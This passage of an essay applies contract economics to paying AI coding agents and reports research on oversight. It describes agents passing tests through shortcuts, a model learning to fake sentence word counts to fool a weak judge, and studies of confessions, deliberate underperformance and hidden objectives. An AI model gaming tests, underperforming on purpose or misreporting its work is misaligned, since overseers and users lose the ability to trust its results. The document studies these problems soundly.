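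Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the agent passed while using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so some of the improvement may come from shortcuts that it didn't detect. The penalty also did nothing directly to make the code clearer, because an agent can write convoluted code without taking any shortcut.

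Nobody seems to have published a trial that applies the economists' advice directly to coding agents by training the same model with a strong and a weak test reward, then asking maintainers to compare the patches that pass. There is good reason to hesitate before following the advice. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example already knows how to teach and decides only how to spend the time, while a model also learns to write working code from the test reward, so weakening that reward might give it cleaner habits but lead to more bugs.

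## Bringing in a third party: inspection, arbitration and reporting schemes

Weakening the reward for passing tests can at best stop it from drawing the agent's effort away from clear code. To pay for clear code directly, the user needs an outsider to judge whether the code is clear, but a hundred-dollar expert opinion costs too much for the tennis club's five-dollar export. The user could buy such opinions only occasionally, or rely on a court or a named evaluator, who can apply vaguer terms than a test suite can. Economists have also designed schemes that use announcements and fines and are supposed to make both sides tell the truth, so that nobody else has to read the code.

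### Paying by score when the provider picks the model

Customers of AI text services usually pay by the token. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that this gives the provider a reason to use a cheaper model than the customer expects. A healthcare firm that buys summaries of medical notes, for example, pays the same rate either way and may blame a poor summary on the randomness of language models. The paper proposes that customers instead pay according to an automated grader's score.

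Suppose the advanced model costs the provider *c* more per answer than a cheap one. Its answers pass the grader with probability *h*, and the cheap model's answers pass with probability *l*. By the inequality from contract theory, the smallest payment per pass that makes the provider use the advanced model is *c*/(*h* − *l*). Since the customer pays it only for answers that pass, the average cost per answer is

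*hc*/(*h* − *l*) = *c*/(1 − *l*/*h*).

The pass rates affect the customer's average payment only through their ratio. If the models pass 80 and 40 percent of the time, the customer pays 2*c* on average. On a much harder task, where they pass 20 and 10 percent of the time, the customer must pay four times as much for each pass, but the average is still 2*c*. Saig and colleagues also found that payments on coding benchmarks depended on the models' relative success rates and not on the difficulty of the task.

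Customers rarely know *c*, because the provider runs the models out of sight. The 2024 paper therefore designs payments around an upper limit on the difference in cost, and proves that the best of these payment schemes correspond to the best statistical tests of whether a score came from the advanced model. The paper tested a conversational task graded by a model judge. Among schemes in which pay never falls as the score rises, the best one paid nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one, and extra for an exceptional one. Not knowing the provider's costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive.

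A customer can make up for a noisy grader by paying more, but no payment is large enough when *h* equals *l*, as it does for the tests on the tennis club's export. That user needs a better grader, at least some of the time.

### A cheap check that decides when to buy a better one

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the customer start with a cheap check and pay for a closer inspection only when the first result makes it worthwhile. To design such a contract, the customer needs to know what each available model costs the provider to run, how often each model produces each result on the cheap check and on the inspection, what an inspection costs, and what good work is worth. The contract specifies in advance which results of the cheap check trigger an inspection, how much the provider earns if there is no inspection,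 and how much it earns for each possible inspection result.

The customer chooses these terms to maximise the value of the work minus payments and inspection costs, knowing that the provider will pick whichever model earns it the most. Sometimes no terms are worth having. In one of the paper's examples, the better model costs the provider 1 more to run and produces work worth 2, so using it would create a gain of 1. But the cheap check doesn't distinguish between the models, and an inspection also costs 1, which uses up the whole gain.

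Saig and colleagues tested the idea on two existing sets of benchmark results. The first contained answers from three older OpenAI models to 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for each long answer without inspection, sent short answers to the human, and paid 47 cents for each one the human preferred. The customer gained $1.00 per answer after payments and inspection costs, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

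No provider faced this contract. The calculation assumes that a provider can only choose among three models that write as they did in the data. Length is trivial to check, but a real provider could fake it with almost no effort by telling a cheap model to write longer answers.

The second set came from six OpenAI models on SWE-bench. The cheap check ran two tests, and the inspection ran eight more. When inspection was cheap, the best contract called for it after the model passed both initial tests. As inspection became more expensive, the best contract called for it only after the model failed both, and eventually not at all. A customer who inspects after failures pays for far fewer inspections, because a model that passes each test 65 percent of the time passes both 42 percent of the time and fails both only 12 percent of the time.

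The customer can save more by inspecting at random. A one-in-ten chance of an inspection that can pay $10 is worth the same to a provider who doesn't mind risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of one that can pay $1,000, but the second requires a hundredth of the inspections. In theory, the customer can keep raising the payment and inspecting less, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that the customer can't commit to an inspection rate or that inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a closer look at code turns up bugs.

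The second assumption shows why random inspection doesn't deter poor work on a single small job. If an expert reads one export in fifty, inspection costs an average of $2 per export. The provider can lose at most the $5 price, and only one time in fifty, so its expected loss is at most 10 cents. A provider that saves more than that by leaving the code convoluted will do so.

Inspection is much more practical when one payment depends on many jobs. Suppose a marketplace sells 1,000 such exports from one provider to different clubs, picks ten at random and has an expert read each for $100, which comes to a dollar per export sold. Reviewers accept 68 percent of good work, as METR's reviewers did with human patches, and 30 percent of poor work. The provider earns a bonus if at least five of the ten pass. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a careful provider earns the bonus about 94 percent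 of the time and a careless one about 15 percent. The difference *h* − *l* rises from 0.38 for a single verdict to 0.79 for the batch. If clear code costs the provider an extra 50 cents per export, a bonus of about $640 on sales of $5,000 is enough to make writing it worthwhile.

The tennis club couldn't arrange this by itself, since it needs only one export. The marketplace should choose reviewers with different tastes, because ten reviewers who share a dislike of some harmless habit would all make the same mistake.

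### Whether checking will become relatively more expensive

A dollar of inspection is reasonable on a five-dollar export, but not if the export's price falls to ten cents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this is the general direction, because the cost of producing work with AI falls much faster than the cost of checking it. They write the cost of automating a task as

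*c*ₐ = *H* / (*K*(*A* + *P*)),

where *H* measures how complex the task is, *K* is computing power, and *A* and *P* are public and proprietary knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

*c*ᵥ = *wt* / *S*,

where *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the work to come out, *S* is the checker's experience, and *w* is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. Ten times as much computing power cuts the first cost by 90 percent and leaves the second where it was. More experienced checkers work faster, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring them makes checking more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI anyway on tasks where automation is cheap and nobody can afford to verify the results. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since the two may have the same blind spots.

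The formulas are assumptions about how costs behave. Catalini and colleagues don't fit them to data, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly the two costs are diverging in software or anywhere else. The claim is also partly true by definition. If somebody turns a form of checking into a measurable procedure, such as a unit test, the paper reclassifies it as production, so "verification" covers only the checking that people haven't yet made cheap.

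The delay *t* also fits hidden quality better than unverifiable quality. A wrong guess about the time zone may go unnoticed for months while someone relies on it. The convoluted code involves hardly any delay, because the user sees the problem on opening the file. The difficulty is convincing an outsider, and the formula has no term for that.

### How courts enforce vague standards

Courts regularly decide whether someone took "reasonable care", although no instrument measures care. They ask what a competent person in the same trade would have done, and they consider expert testimony, trade customs and records. The claimant in a civil case usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A court can therefore apply a standard, in Scott and Triantis's sense, without being certain, so it can verify much that a test suite can't.

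In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. If opening the settings file to check the tennis club's time zone costs a cent, and guessing brings a 10 percent chance of a $20 repair, the agent skipped a one-cent precaution against an expected loss of $2, so guessing was careless. A court can reach that conclusion even if the contract never mentions time zones, but only after someone finds the guess in the agent's log.

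A contract can also make payment depend on the buyer's satisfaction, although this gives the buyer a reason to pretend to be dissatisfied. When the work is a matter of personal taste, American courts generally ask whether the buyer's dissatisfaction is honest. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), an artist had agreed that a father need not pay for a portrait of his dead daughter unless it satisfied him. It didn't, and the Michigan court refused to make him pay, without having to decide whether the portrait was good. Courts may find the buyer's honesty easier to judge than the quality of the work, because a buyer who rejects work without opening it, or starts to complain only after finding a lower price, leaves evidence of bad faith.

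When the work is commercial or technical, courts tend to ask whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied. *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983) concerned aluminium walls for a General Motors factory. The contract let the owner decide whether the work was acceptable, and General Motors' representative rejected the walls because the finish didn't look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Although everyone could see the flaw, the court upheld a verdict for the company that put up the walls, because a reasonable factory owner would not have insisted on a perfect finish.

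Courts would probably treat a clause requiring that code satisfy the user like the one for the factory wall, because other programmers can judge code. That protects the provider against a user who rejects good work to save money, but it again means paying expert witnesses. Their fees make the right to sue worth almost nothing for the five-dollar export. They may be worthwhile for a large software contract, where the parties can save time by naming a programmer as the arbitrator, or private judge.

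### Who decides that a customer's problem is resolved

Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service charge for results. Intercom has charged 99 cents for each problem its agent Fin resolves. Under its terms, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

The business's customer therefore decides, rather than Intercom or the business that pays the fee. The customer doesn't pay the fee, so has no reason to lie about the answer, and has just tried to use it. In these respects the customer is a better judge than an expensive outsider would be.

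The provider is also paid when a customer goes silent, which happens both when customers have what they need and when they give up. Suppose 95 percent of customers with a good answer leave or confirm it, while 40 percent of those with a bad answer leave without another word. The provider then earns an average of 94 cents from a good answer and 40 cents from a bad one. It has a reason to spend up to 54 cents on turning a bad answer into a good one, but also a reason to make human help harder to find, so that more customers with bad answers leave silently. The business can see this in the transcripts, and can see customers return with the same problem a week later. To get lower fees as a result, it would need terms that cancel the charge when a customer comes back, or an outsider who reads a sample of the silent conversations.

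### Escrow and the named evaluator

With *escrow*, the buyer deposits the money with a neutral party at the start, and a named evaluator decides whether it goes to the seller or back to the buyer. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a set of rules from the cryptocurrency project Virtuals Protocol, uses this arrangement for AI agents that hire one another. Escrow removes the need to sue for payment. Because the evaluator is named beforehand, a buyer or seller who doesn't trust the evaluator can object before agreeing to the deal.

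It doesn't make the evaluator any better at judging. If the evaluator is a test suite, the provider still receives full payment for the convoluted export. If it is a model judge, the provider may learn which features earn high scores. A human expert still charges a hundred dollars, and one who depends on a large provider for future work has a reason to favor that provider over a tennis club that will never return. To address this conflict of interest, the buyer and seller could let a marketplace draw the evaluator at random from a list both had approved.

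### Making both sides tell the truth

Every arrangement so far needs a third party to inspect the work or its results. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that this inspection may be unnecessary if both parties know the quality. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues explain the idea in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), using a good worth 14 or 10 to the buyer and a fine of 9. The version here changes one price to simplify their example.

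The provider delivers code that is worth 14 to the user if it is clear and 10 if it is convoluted. The user then announces a value. If the user announces 14, the user pays 14 and the process ends. If the user announces 10, the provider can accept 10 or challenge the announcement. After a challenge, the user pays a fine of 9 and is offered the code for 12. If the user accepts, the provider receives both the 12 and the fine. If the user refuses, there is no sale, the provider also pays a fine of 9, and both fines go to an outsider.

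| What happens | Code worth 14 | Code worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| User announces 14 | User 0, provider 14 | User −4, provider 14 |
| User announces 10, no challenge | User 4, provider 10 | User 0, provider 10 |
| User announces 10, provider challenges, user accepts at 12 | User −7, provider 21 | User −11, provider 21 |
| User announces 10, provider challenges, user refuses | User −9, provider −9 | User −9, provider −9 |

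We can predict what the two will do by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the code is worth 14, and the user has announced 10 and been challenged. The user loses the fine whether or not they accept the code. Buying something worth 14 for 12 is better than refusing it, so they accept. The provider can foresee this and will challenge, because receiving 21 is better than receiving 10. The user can foresee the challenge, so they announce 14 to avoid losing 7.

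If the code is worth 10, a user who has announced 10 would refuse to buy it for 12. The provider would then lose 9 by challenging instead of earning 10, and so leaves the announcement alone. In both cases the user tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. The offer at 12 works because only a user who has lied would take it. (Aghion and colleagues offer the good at 6, a price that would attract an honest buyer too, so they add a coin toss for the good after a refusal.)

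The provider now earns 4 more for clear code than for convoluted code, and will write clear code if the extra cost is below 4. In the inequality *b*(*h* − *l*) > *c*, *h* is 1 and *l* is 0, as they would be with a perfect judge. Yet the enforcer only recorded an announcement and collected payments, and didn't need to understand the code.

### The argument over indescribable contingencies

This result posed a problem for the theory of incomplete contracts. Grossman and Hart had assumed that the parties couldn't describe in advance what would matter, such as the ash in the coal. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the parties may not need to. The user and provider can't list every way in which code might be convoluted, but they may be able to foresee that the export will be worth 14 or 10. They can write the contract in terms of those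 values and fill in the physical details later, using announcements and challenges to keep both parties honest.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, shows how such a contract can also produce the right investments. The seller spends *e*₁ on research that determines the good's value to the buyer, *v*(*e*₁). The buyer spends *e*₂ on an input that lowers the seller's production cost, *c*(*e*₂). A court can't verify the spending, the value or the cost. After both sides have truthfully announced the value and the cost, the buyer pays *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant. The seller is left with

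*v*(*e*₁) + *c*(*e*₂) + *k* − *c*(*e*₂) − *e*₁ = *v*(*e*₁) + *k* − *e*₁,

and so receives the full benefit of the research. By the same calculation, the buyer bears the full production cost and chooses *e*₂ to make *c*(*e*₂) + *e*₂ as small as possible. Nobody had to describe the good.

Maskin notes that a court's inability to verify the parties' actions may still limit what a contract can achieve. The theorem shows only that being unable to describe the future need not make things worse, provided the parties can assign probabilities to what they might gain or lose. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people.

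*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) defended the older theory with a model in which such schemes fail. As Maskin explains, the argument depends on *renegotiation*, which lets the parties replace the contract whenever both would gain from a new one. The scheme threatens both parties with a bad outcome, so both have reason to agree on something else.

Using the numbers above, suppose the code is worth 14, the user has announced 10, and the provider has challenged. If the user refuses the offer at 12, the provider owes 9 to an outsider and the code goes unused. The two can recover 9 + 14 = 23 by agreeing to cancel the provider's fine and complete the sale. If they split this equally, the user gains 11.5 from refusing, compared with 2 from accepting, so the user refuses. The provider ends up with −9 + 11.5 = 2.5, less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping quiet.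 The provider therefore doesn't challenge, and the user lies and keeps the extra 4.

The fine can't go to the user, because that would reward the user even more directly for refusing. Maskin replaces it with a gamble. A seller whose challenge fails has an equal chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from the buyer, and a computer settles the gamble immediately. The buyer gains nothing on average by making an honest challenge fail, while a seller who dislikes risk will avoid unjustified challenges. Maskin and Tirole also suspect that fully rational parties could commit themselves not to renegotiate.

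The gamble seems a poor fit for AI agents' work. A provider that sells millions of small jobs hardly cares whether it wins or loses a few dollars on one of them, and stakes large enough to matter to it would be far too large for the tennis club. A ban on renegotiation looks more practical, since an escrow system could collect the fines automatically, before the parties had time to make a new deal.

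Hart eventually conceded that the critics had a point about the theory's foundations. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored* quotes the finance professor Luigi Zingales, who wrote that Hart, at 60, "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat". Maskin did not want economists to abandon the theory while they looked for better foundations.

### How a small doubt breaks the scheme

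The argument for truth-telling assumes that each side knows the quality, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if each side is only almost certain of the quality. Suppose the code is equally likely to be worth 14 or 10, and the user's impression is wrong one time in 10,000 and the provider's about one time in 100.

A provider with a good impression of the code is 99 percent sure that it is worth 14. Then the user announces 10. If the provider expects users to be honest, it must conclude that the user got a bad impression. The user's impressions are much more reliable than the provider's, so under the probabilities that Aghion and colleagues use, the provider is now about 99.5 percent sure that the code is worth only 10. The provider doesn't challenge the announcement, because a challenge would probably fail. But this means that a user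 with a good impression can safely lie and announce 10, so the provider can't reasonably expect users to be honest.

The result provably fails even when people randomise between honesty and lies, so honesty doesn't become even approximately right as the errors shrink towards zero. With a slightly different pattern of errors, there is also a stable outcome in which the user always announces 10 and the provider never challenges.

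Aghion and colleagues prove that the problem extends to every scheme of this step-by-step kind whose goal fails a condition called *Maskin monotonicity*. Even if the scheme achieves that goal under certainty, some arbitrarily small doubt also lets in a bad outcome. To see what the condition requires, suppose the deal is "the user gets the code for 10", and the code turns out to be worth 14 instead of 10. The user likes this deal at least as much as before compared with any alternative, and the provider's preferences haven't changed, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the same deal. Paying more for better work, which is the purpose here, therefore breaks the condition.

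Doubts about code are substantial, as METR's reviews of human patches showed. When the person who has to maintain the code says "this is convoluted", the provider has good reason to defer, and a dishonest user can exploit that.

### What people did in the laboratory

Even with perfect information, people don't behave as the table predicts. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), sellers chose how much effort to put into a good, and buyers then announced its value under a scheme like the one above. Both sides knew the true value. If it was 200 and the buyer announced 100, for example, the seller could challenge. The buyer would then be fined and offered the good for slightly more than 100, which a selfish buyer would accept.

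Buyers rejected such offers about 80 percent of the time. They typically understated the value slightly and correctly expected sellers to let it pass. Sellers did so because they correctly expected angry buyers to refuse the offer, which would cost the seller a fine. When given the choice, most pairs opted out of the scheme.

Fehr and colleagues attribute the refusals to retaliation. A buyer who has just paid a large fine for a small lie can hurt the seller by giving up a modest profit, and many were willing to do so. Random mistakes don't explain the pattern, since they would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. In a questionnaire two weeks before the experiment, participants had reported how readily they repay unkindness. Buyers who reported being more vengeful told more small lies, perhaps because they knew they would refuse the offer if challenged.

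Making honesty more profitable reduced small lies, but only 35 percent of pairs kept the scheme. Smaller fines did little to calm people. With these fines, buyers still rejected 65 percent of offers that followed small understatements, and told the truth only 34.5 percent of the time.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, also found frequent lying when both sides had perfect information. But these are failures of particular designs. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, designed a scheme that took retaliation into account and found high rates of truth-telling. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, had the parties report simultaneously, and proved that their scheme still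 works when the parties have small doubts. It worked well in the laboratory, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice. So the idea may be sound, at least when the experimenter shows participants the value of the good.

### What a reporting scheme would need from an AI agent

The party that challenges has to know the quality of the work and care about the fine. A human craftsman does both. When an AI agent does the work, the provider has money to lose but hasn't read the code. The agent has processed every line but owns nothing, so a fine won't influence it unless training or instructions have made it act as if fines matter.

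The provider could pay the fines and let the agent decide when to challenge. It would then lose money whenever the agent misjudged its own work, which may be often. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by humans. An agent with that bias would challenge honest users, who would refuse the offer, and both sides would pay fines. With enough jobs, the provider could measure how often this happened and tell the agent to challenge less, but users who noticed could then safely understate more.

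Software may be less prone to retaliation than people are. An agent buying for the user could accept the offer at 12 after a fair challenge, simply because 14 is more than 12. But language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of spite, so someone would have to test this before relying on it.

### Training models to report their own shortcomings

Developers have recently tried a more direct way to learn what an agent can tell about its own work. OpenAI trains models to produce a second output, called a *confession*, after the main answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a grader rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for admitting it. It therefore loses nothing by being honest, whereas Moore and Repullo's scheme uses fines to deter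 lying.

They argue that training models to confess should work because true confessions are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of honestly solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so training will favour fooling the grader. A separate grader judges the confession, and a lie might fool it half the time too. But in a true confession, the model can point to the line where it cheated, which the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, training will favour honest confessions.

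They tested this with a deliberately weak model judge that was bad at counting, on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In one confession, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences with word counts but had not met those counts.

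Each confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer achieved it, and notes uncertainties and judgement calls. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on several kinds of misbehaviour that the training hadn't covered. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became clearly more likely to admit that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. Results got worse in a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't state its reason for giving them.

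According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the habit carried over to admitting hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* uses a separate set of weights for honest reporting and switches them off while the model does its main task, so training them can't alter the work. Confessions use the same weights for both, so training for honesty could in theory make the work worse.

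For the tennis club, this looks most useful for hidden quality. An agent could use the section on uncertainties to report that it guessed the time zone. Convoluted code is harder to catch this way. Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess more often when they are confused than when they have misbehaved on purpose, and an agent that mistakes four layers of helper functions for good design would see nothing to confess. They also note that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

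A confession could still serve as the cheap first check in an adaptive contract, with an expert reading only the parts of the code the agent flagged. The user would have to be careful about lowering the price in response, because OpenAI's method depends on the model facing no penalty for confessing. If each admitted fault reduced the provider's payment, the provider would earn more from a model that admitted less, and the provider often influences how the model is trained or instructed.

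## Enforcing judgement through a continuing relationship

Inspection, arbitration and reporting schemes all need an outsider, even if only to collect fines. A firm that expects to hire the same worker again can sometimes do without one. Suppose the tennis club employs a human programmer every month and promises an extra $100 whenever the code is clear. Both can tell whether it is, and the club could save $100 by falsely calling clear code convoluted. But the programmer would then stop trying to write clear code, and if the club expects to lose more than $100 as a result, it will pay the bonus.

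Economists call this kind of understanding a *relational contract*, which both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship. In an *explicit contract*, pay depends on verifiable measures and an enforcer applies the terms. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) traces the term "relational contract" to legal scholars who noticed how often people in long-term dealings rely on each other instead of the courts. Watson warns that relational contracts aren't necessarily informal, since people also write down detailed agreements that no court could enforce. The club's promise would still be relational if it were in a signed document, because nobody could prove that the code was clear.

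### Why a firm would pay a bonus it could refuse

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows when such a promise is credible. In the model, a worker's effort *a* is the probability that the work succeeds, and a success is worth 1 to the firm. The firm and the worker both see whether the work succeeded, but no court can verify it. The firm pays a base salary and promises a bonus *b* after each success. The worker trusts the firm until it refuses to pay the bonus, then never trusts it again.

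Refusing saves the firm *b* once. Paying preserves a profit of *V* in every later period. If *r* is the discount rate, a payment of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth 1/*r* today. The firm therefore pays only if

*V*/*r* ≥ *b*, or *V* ≥ *rb*.

If employing the programmer leaves the tennis club $5 a month better off after all pay, and the club's discount rate is 1 percent a month, the relationship is worth $500 to the club. The club can therefore credibly promise to pay $100 but not $600. The programmer can do the same calculation and won't work harder for a promise of $600.

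The profit also depends on the bonus, since a larger bonus brings more effort. Suppose effort costs the worker *γa*². The worker chooses *a* = *b*/(2*γ*), and the firm sets the salary so that the job is only just better than the outside wage *w*. The firm's profit per period is then

*V*(*b*) = (2*b* − *b*²)/(4*γ*) − *w*,

which is highest at *b* = 1, where the worker receives the full value of a success. With *γ* = 3 and *w* = 0.02, a firm with a discount rate of 5 percent can credibly promise that full bonus. At 7 percent the most it can promise is 0.89, and at 10 percent it can't promise anything. Smaller bonuses don't help at 10 percent, because they bring too little effort to make the relationship worth keeping.

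The discount rate also covers the chance that the relationship will end for some other reason. If the interest rate is *s* and the relationship ends with probability *q* after each period, *r* is (*s* + *q*)/(1 − *q*), so an interest rate of 3 percent and a 5 percent chance of ending give 8.4 percent. A known end date is much worse, because it stops the promise of a bonus from working in any period. The firm has no reason to pay the last bonus, so the worker makes no effort in the last period. The firm then has no future effort to lose by withholding the bonus in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

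The assumption that the worker will never trust the firm again after a broken promise is a strong one. Both sides would gain by starting afresh, and if the firm expects that to happen, it has less to lose by cheating. Baker and colleagues set this problem aside, but they show that the arrangement doesn't require the firm to keep the same worker. A new one could arrive every period, as long as each learns how the firm treated earlier workers.

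### Adding a bonus on an imperfect test

In 1992 Sears abolished the commission it paid mechanics in its car-repair shops, when California officials were preparing to close the shops across the state. The commission depended on the profit from repairs that customers authorised. Sears could measure that profit exactly, but rewarding it led mechanics to mislead customers into authorising repairs they didn't need.

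Many firms combine a measure of this kind with judgement. Baker and colleagues model this by adding a verifiable test, which the worker passes with probability *μa*. The multiplier *μ* is the effect of effort on the test relative to its effect on the real value of the work. It averages 1 but varies from period to period, and the worker knows its value before choosing how hard to work. When *μ* is well above 1, the tennis club's programmer can pass the tests with small fixes that are worth little, while near 0, days of valuable work barely affect the tests. The variance of *μ*, written *v*, measures the test's distortion.

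The firm now pays an enforceable bonus *β* when the worker passes the test, as well as the judgement bonus *b*. The worker chooses *a* = (*b* + *μβ*)/(2*γ*), which is too much effort when the test is easy to influence and too little when it is hard. For any judgement bonus, the most profitable test bonus is

*β* = (1 − *b*)/(1 + *v*).

The test bonus makes up part of whatever incentive the judgement bonus leaves out, and a more distorted test makes up less of it. With this test bonus, the firm's profit is

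*V*(*b*) = [1 − (1 − *b*)²*v*/(1 + *v*)]/(4*γ*) − *w*.

A firm that breaks its promise can no longer use judgement, but it can still use the test. Its profit is then *V*(0), which equals 1/[4*γ*(1 + *v*)] − *w*. If that is positive, the firm loses only the difference between *V*(*b*) and *V*(0), so it pays the judgement bonus only if

*V*(*b*) − *V*(0) = *b*(2 − *b*)*v*/[4*γ*(1 + *v*)] ≥ *rb*.

Dividing by *b* and rearranging gives the largest credible judgement bonus,

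*b* = 2 − 4*γr*(1 + *v*)/*v*.

If the formula gives a negative number, no judgement bonus is credible. If it gives more than 1, the firm sets the bonus at 1, since a larger one would reduce its profit.

The table uses *γ* = 3, a discount rate of 8 percent and an outside wage of 0.02. In the rows where a firm would lose money by relying on the test alone, a firm that breaks its promise shuts down and earns nothing. The formula doesn't apply in those rows, so the bonus comes from *V*(*b*) = *rb*.

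| Distortion of the test (*v*) | Profit from the test alone | Judgement bonus | Test bonus | Profit from the best credible contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0.063 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |
| 4 | loss | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
| 10 | loss | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.057 |
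| No test | none | 0.69 | none | 0.056 |

At a distortion of 2, the firm earns 0.053 per period by keeping its promise and 0.008 by relying on the test alone. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the difference of 0.045 per period is worth 0.56, which is the bonus the firm can promise.

Now suppose the test improves and the distortion falls to 0.9. The firm can earn 0.024 from the test alone, so it has less to lose by cheating. Even a tiny judgement bonus would add only 0.079 to the firm's profit per period for each unit of bonus, less than the 0.08 needed to make paying it worthwhile. The worker therefore no longer believes any promise of a judgement bonus, and profit falls by more than half. If a success is worth $10,000, the better test costs the firm almost $290 per period. The firm bears the whole loss because the worker still gets only the outside wage, but the total they can share is smaller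 however they divide it.

The firm would do better with no test than with either version. It can't just agree to ignore the test, because the test would still be available after a broken promise. The test's distortion has to fall to about 0.15 before the firm earns as much as it did when the distortion was 2.

None of this can happen in a one-off deal. Watson points out that better verifiability can only help in such a deal, since the parties have no future cooperation for it to undermine.

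The result also assumes that the worker will accept a test-based contract from a firm that has just cheated. In laboratory experiments by Fehr and colleagues, buyers often gave up a profit to hurt a seller who had fined them. If cheated workers are similarly vengeful, the firm can't switch to a test-based contract after breaking a promise, and improving the test reduces the credibility of its promises much less.

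### When a better test makes judgement more credible

The lower rows of the table show the opposite effect. When the distortion falls from 10 to 4, the judgement bonus rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. The test still isn't good enough to use alone, so the firm's position after a broken promise stays the same. But a small test bonus makes the continuing relationship more profitable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its promises.

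The effect is much larger when a judgement bonus alone falls just short of being credible. At a discount rate of 9 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, no judgement bonus is credible without a test, and the firm would lose money if it relied only on a test with a distortion of 4. The firm can employ the worker profitably only by using both, which supports a judgement bonus of 0.56 and a profit of about 0.050.

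Whether a better test helps or harms the relationship therefore depends largely on what the firm could do after breaking its promise. Baker and colleagues use Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, as an example of a test that supports judgement. Its workers received no base salary. About half their pay came from a fixed rate for each item, and the rest was a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability, ideas and cooperation. The bonuses took half the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so the company was strongly tempted not to pay them. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, partly because of the piece rate, so the company had a great deal to lose if they stopped trusting it.

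Lincoln's piece rate was so productive that it would probably have made money on its own, in which case the model predicts that it should weaken the bonus. The two supported each other instead, perhaps because the piece rate also depended on trust. Workers who produce more have to worry that the firm will cut the rate, and Lincoln promised to change it only after important technological innovations. If the company had broken its word on bonuses, workers might have stopped believing that promise too. Baker and colleagues make this point about explicit contracts in general, but one successful company can't confirm that it explains what happened at Lincoln.

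Lincoln's supervisors also counted output, which the piece rate already rewarded. Baker and colleagues suggest that this let them correct for the piece rate's distortions. In their model, a firm that learns *μ* after the work is done can produce exactly the right effort by paying 1/*μ* when the worker passes the test. The right bonus is 0.5 when *μ* is 2, and 2 when *μ* is 0.5. If *μ* always lies between those values, an explicit contract can guarantee 0.5 and leave the rest to judgement. The promise is hardest to believe when *μ* is 0.5, meaning the test was hard to influence, because the firm then owes an extra 1.5 that no court will enforce. A firm that can't credibly promise that much should guarantee somewhat more than 0.5. This reduces what it has to promise when the test is hard to influence, though it will overpay a little when the test is easy to influence.

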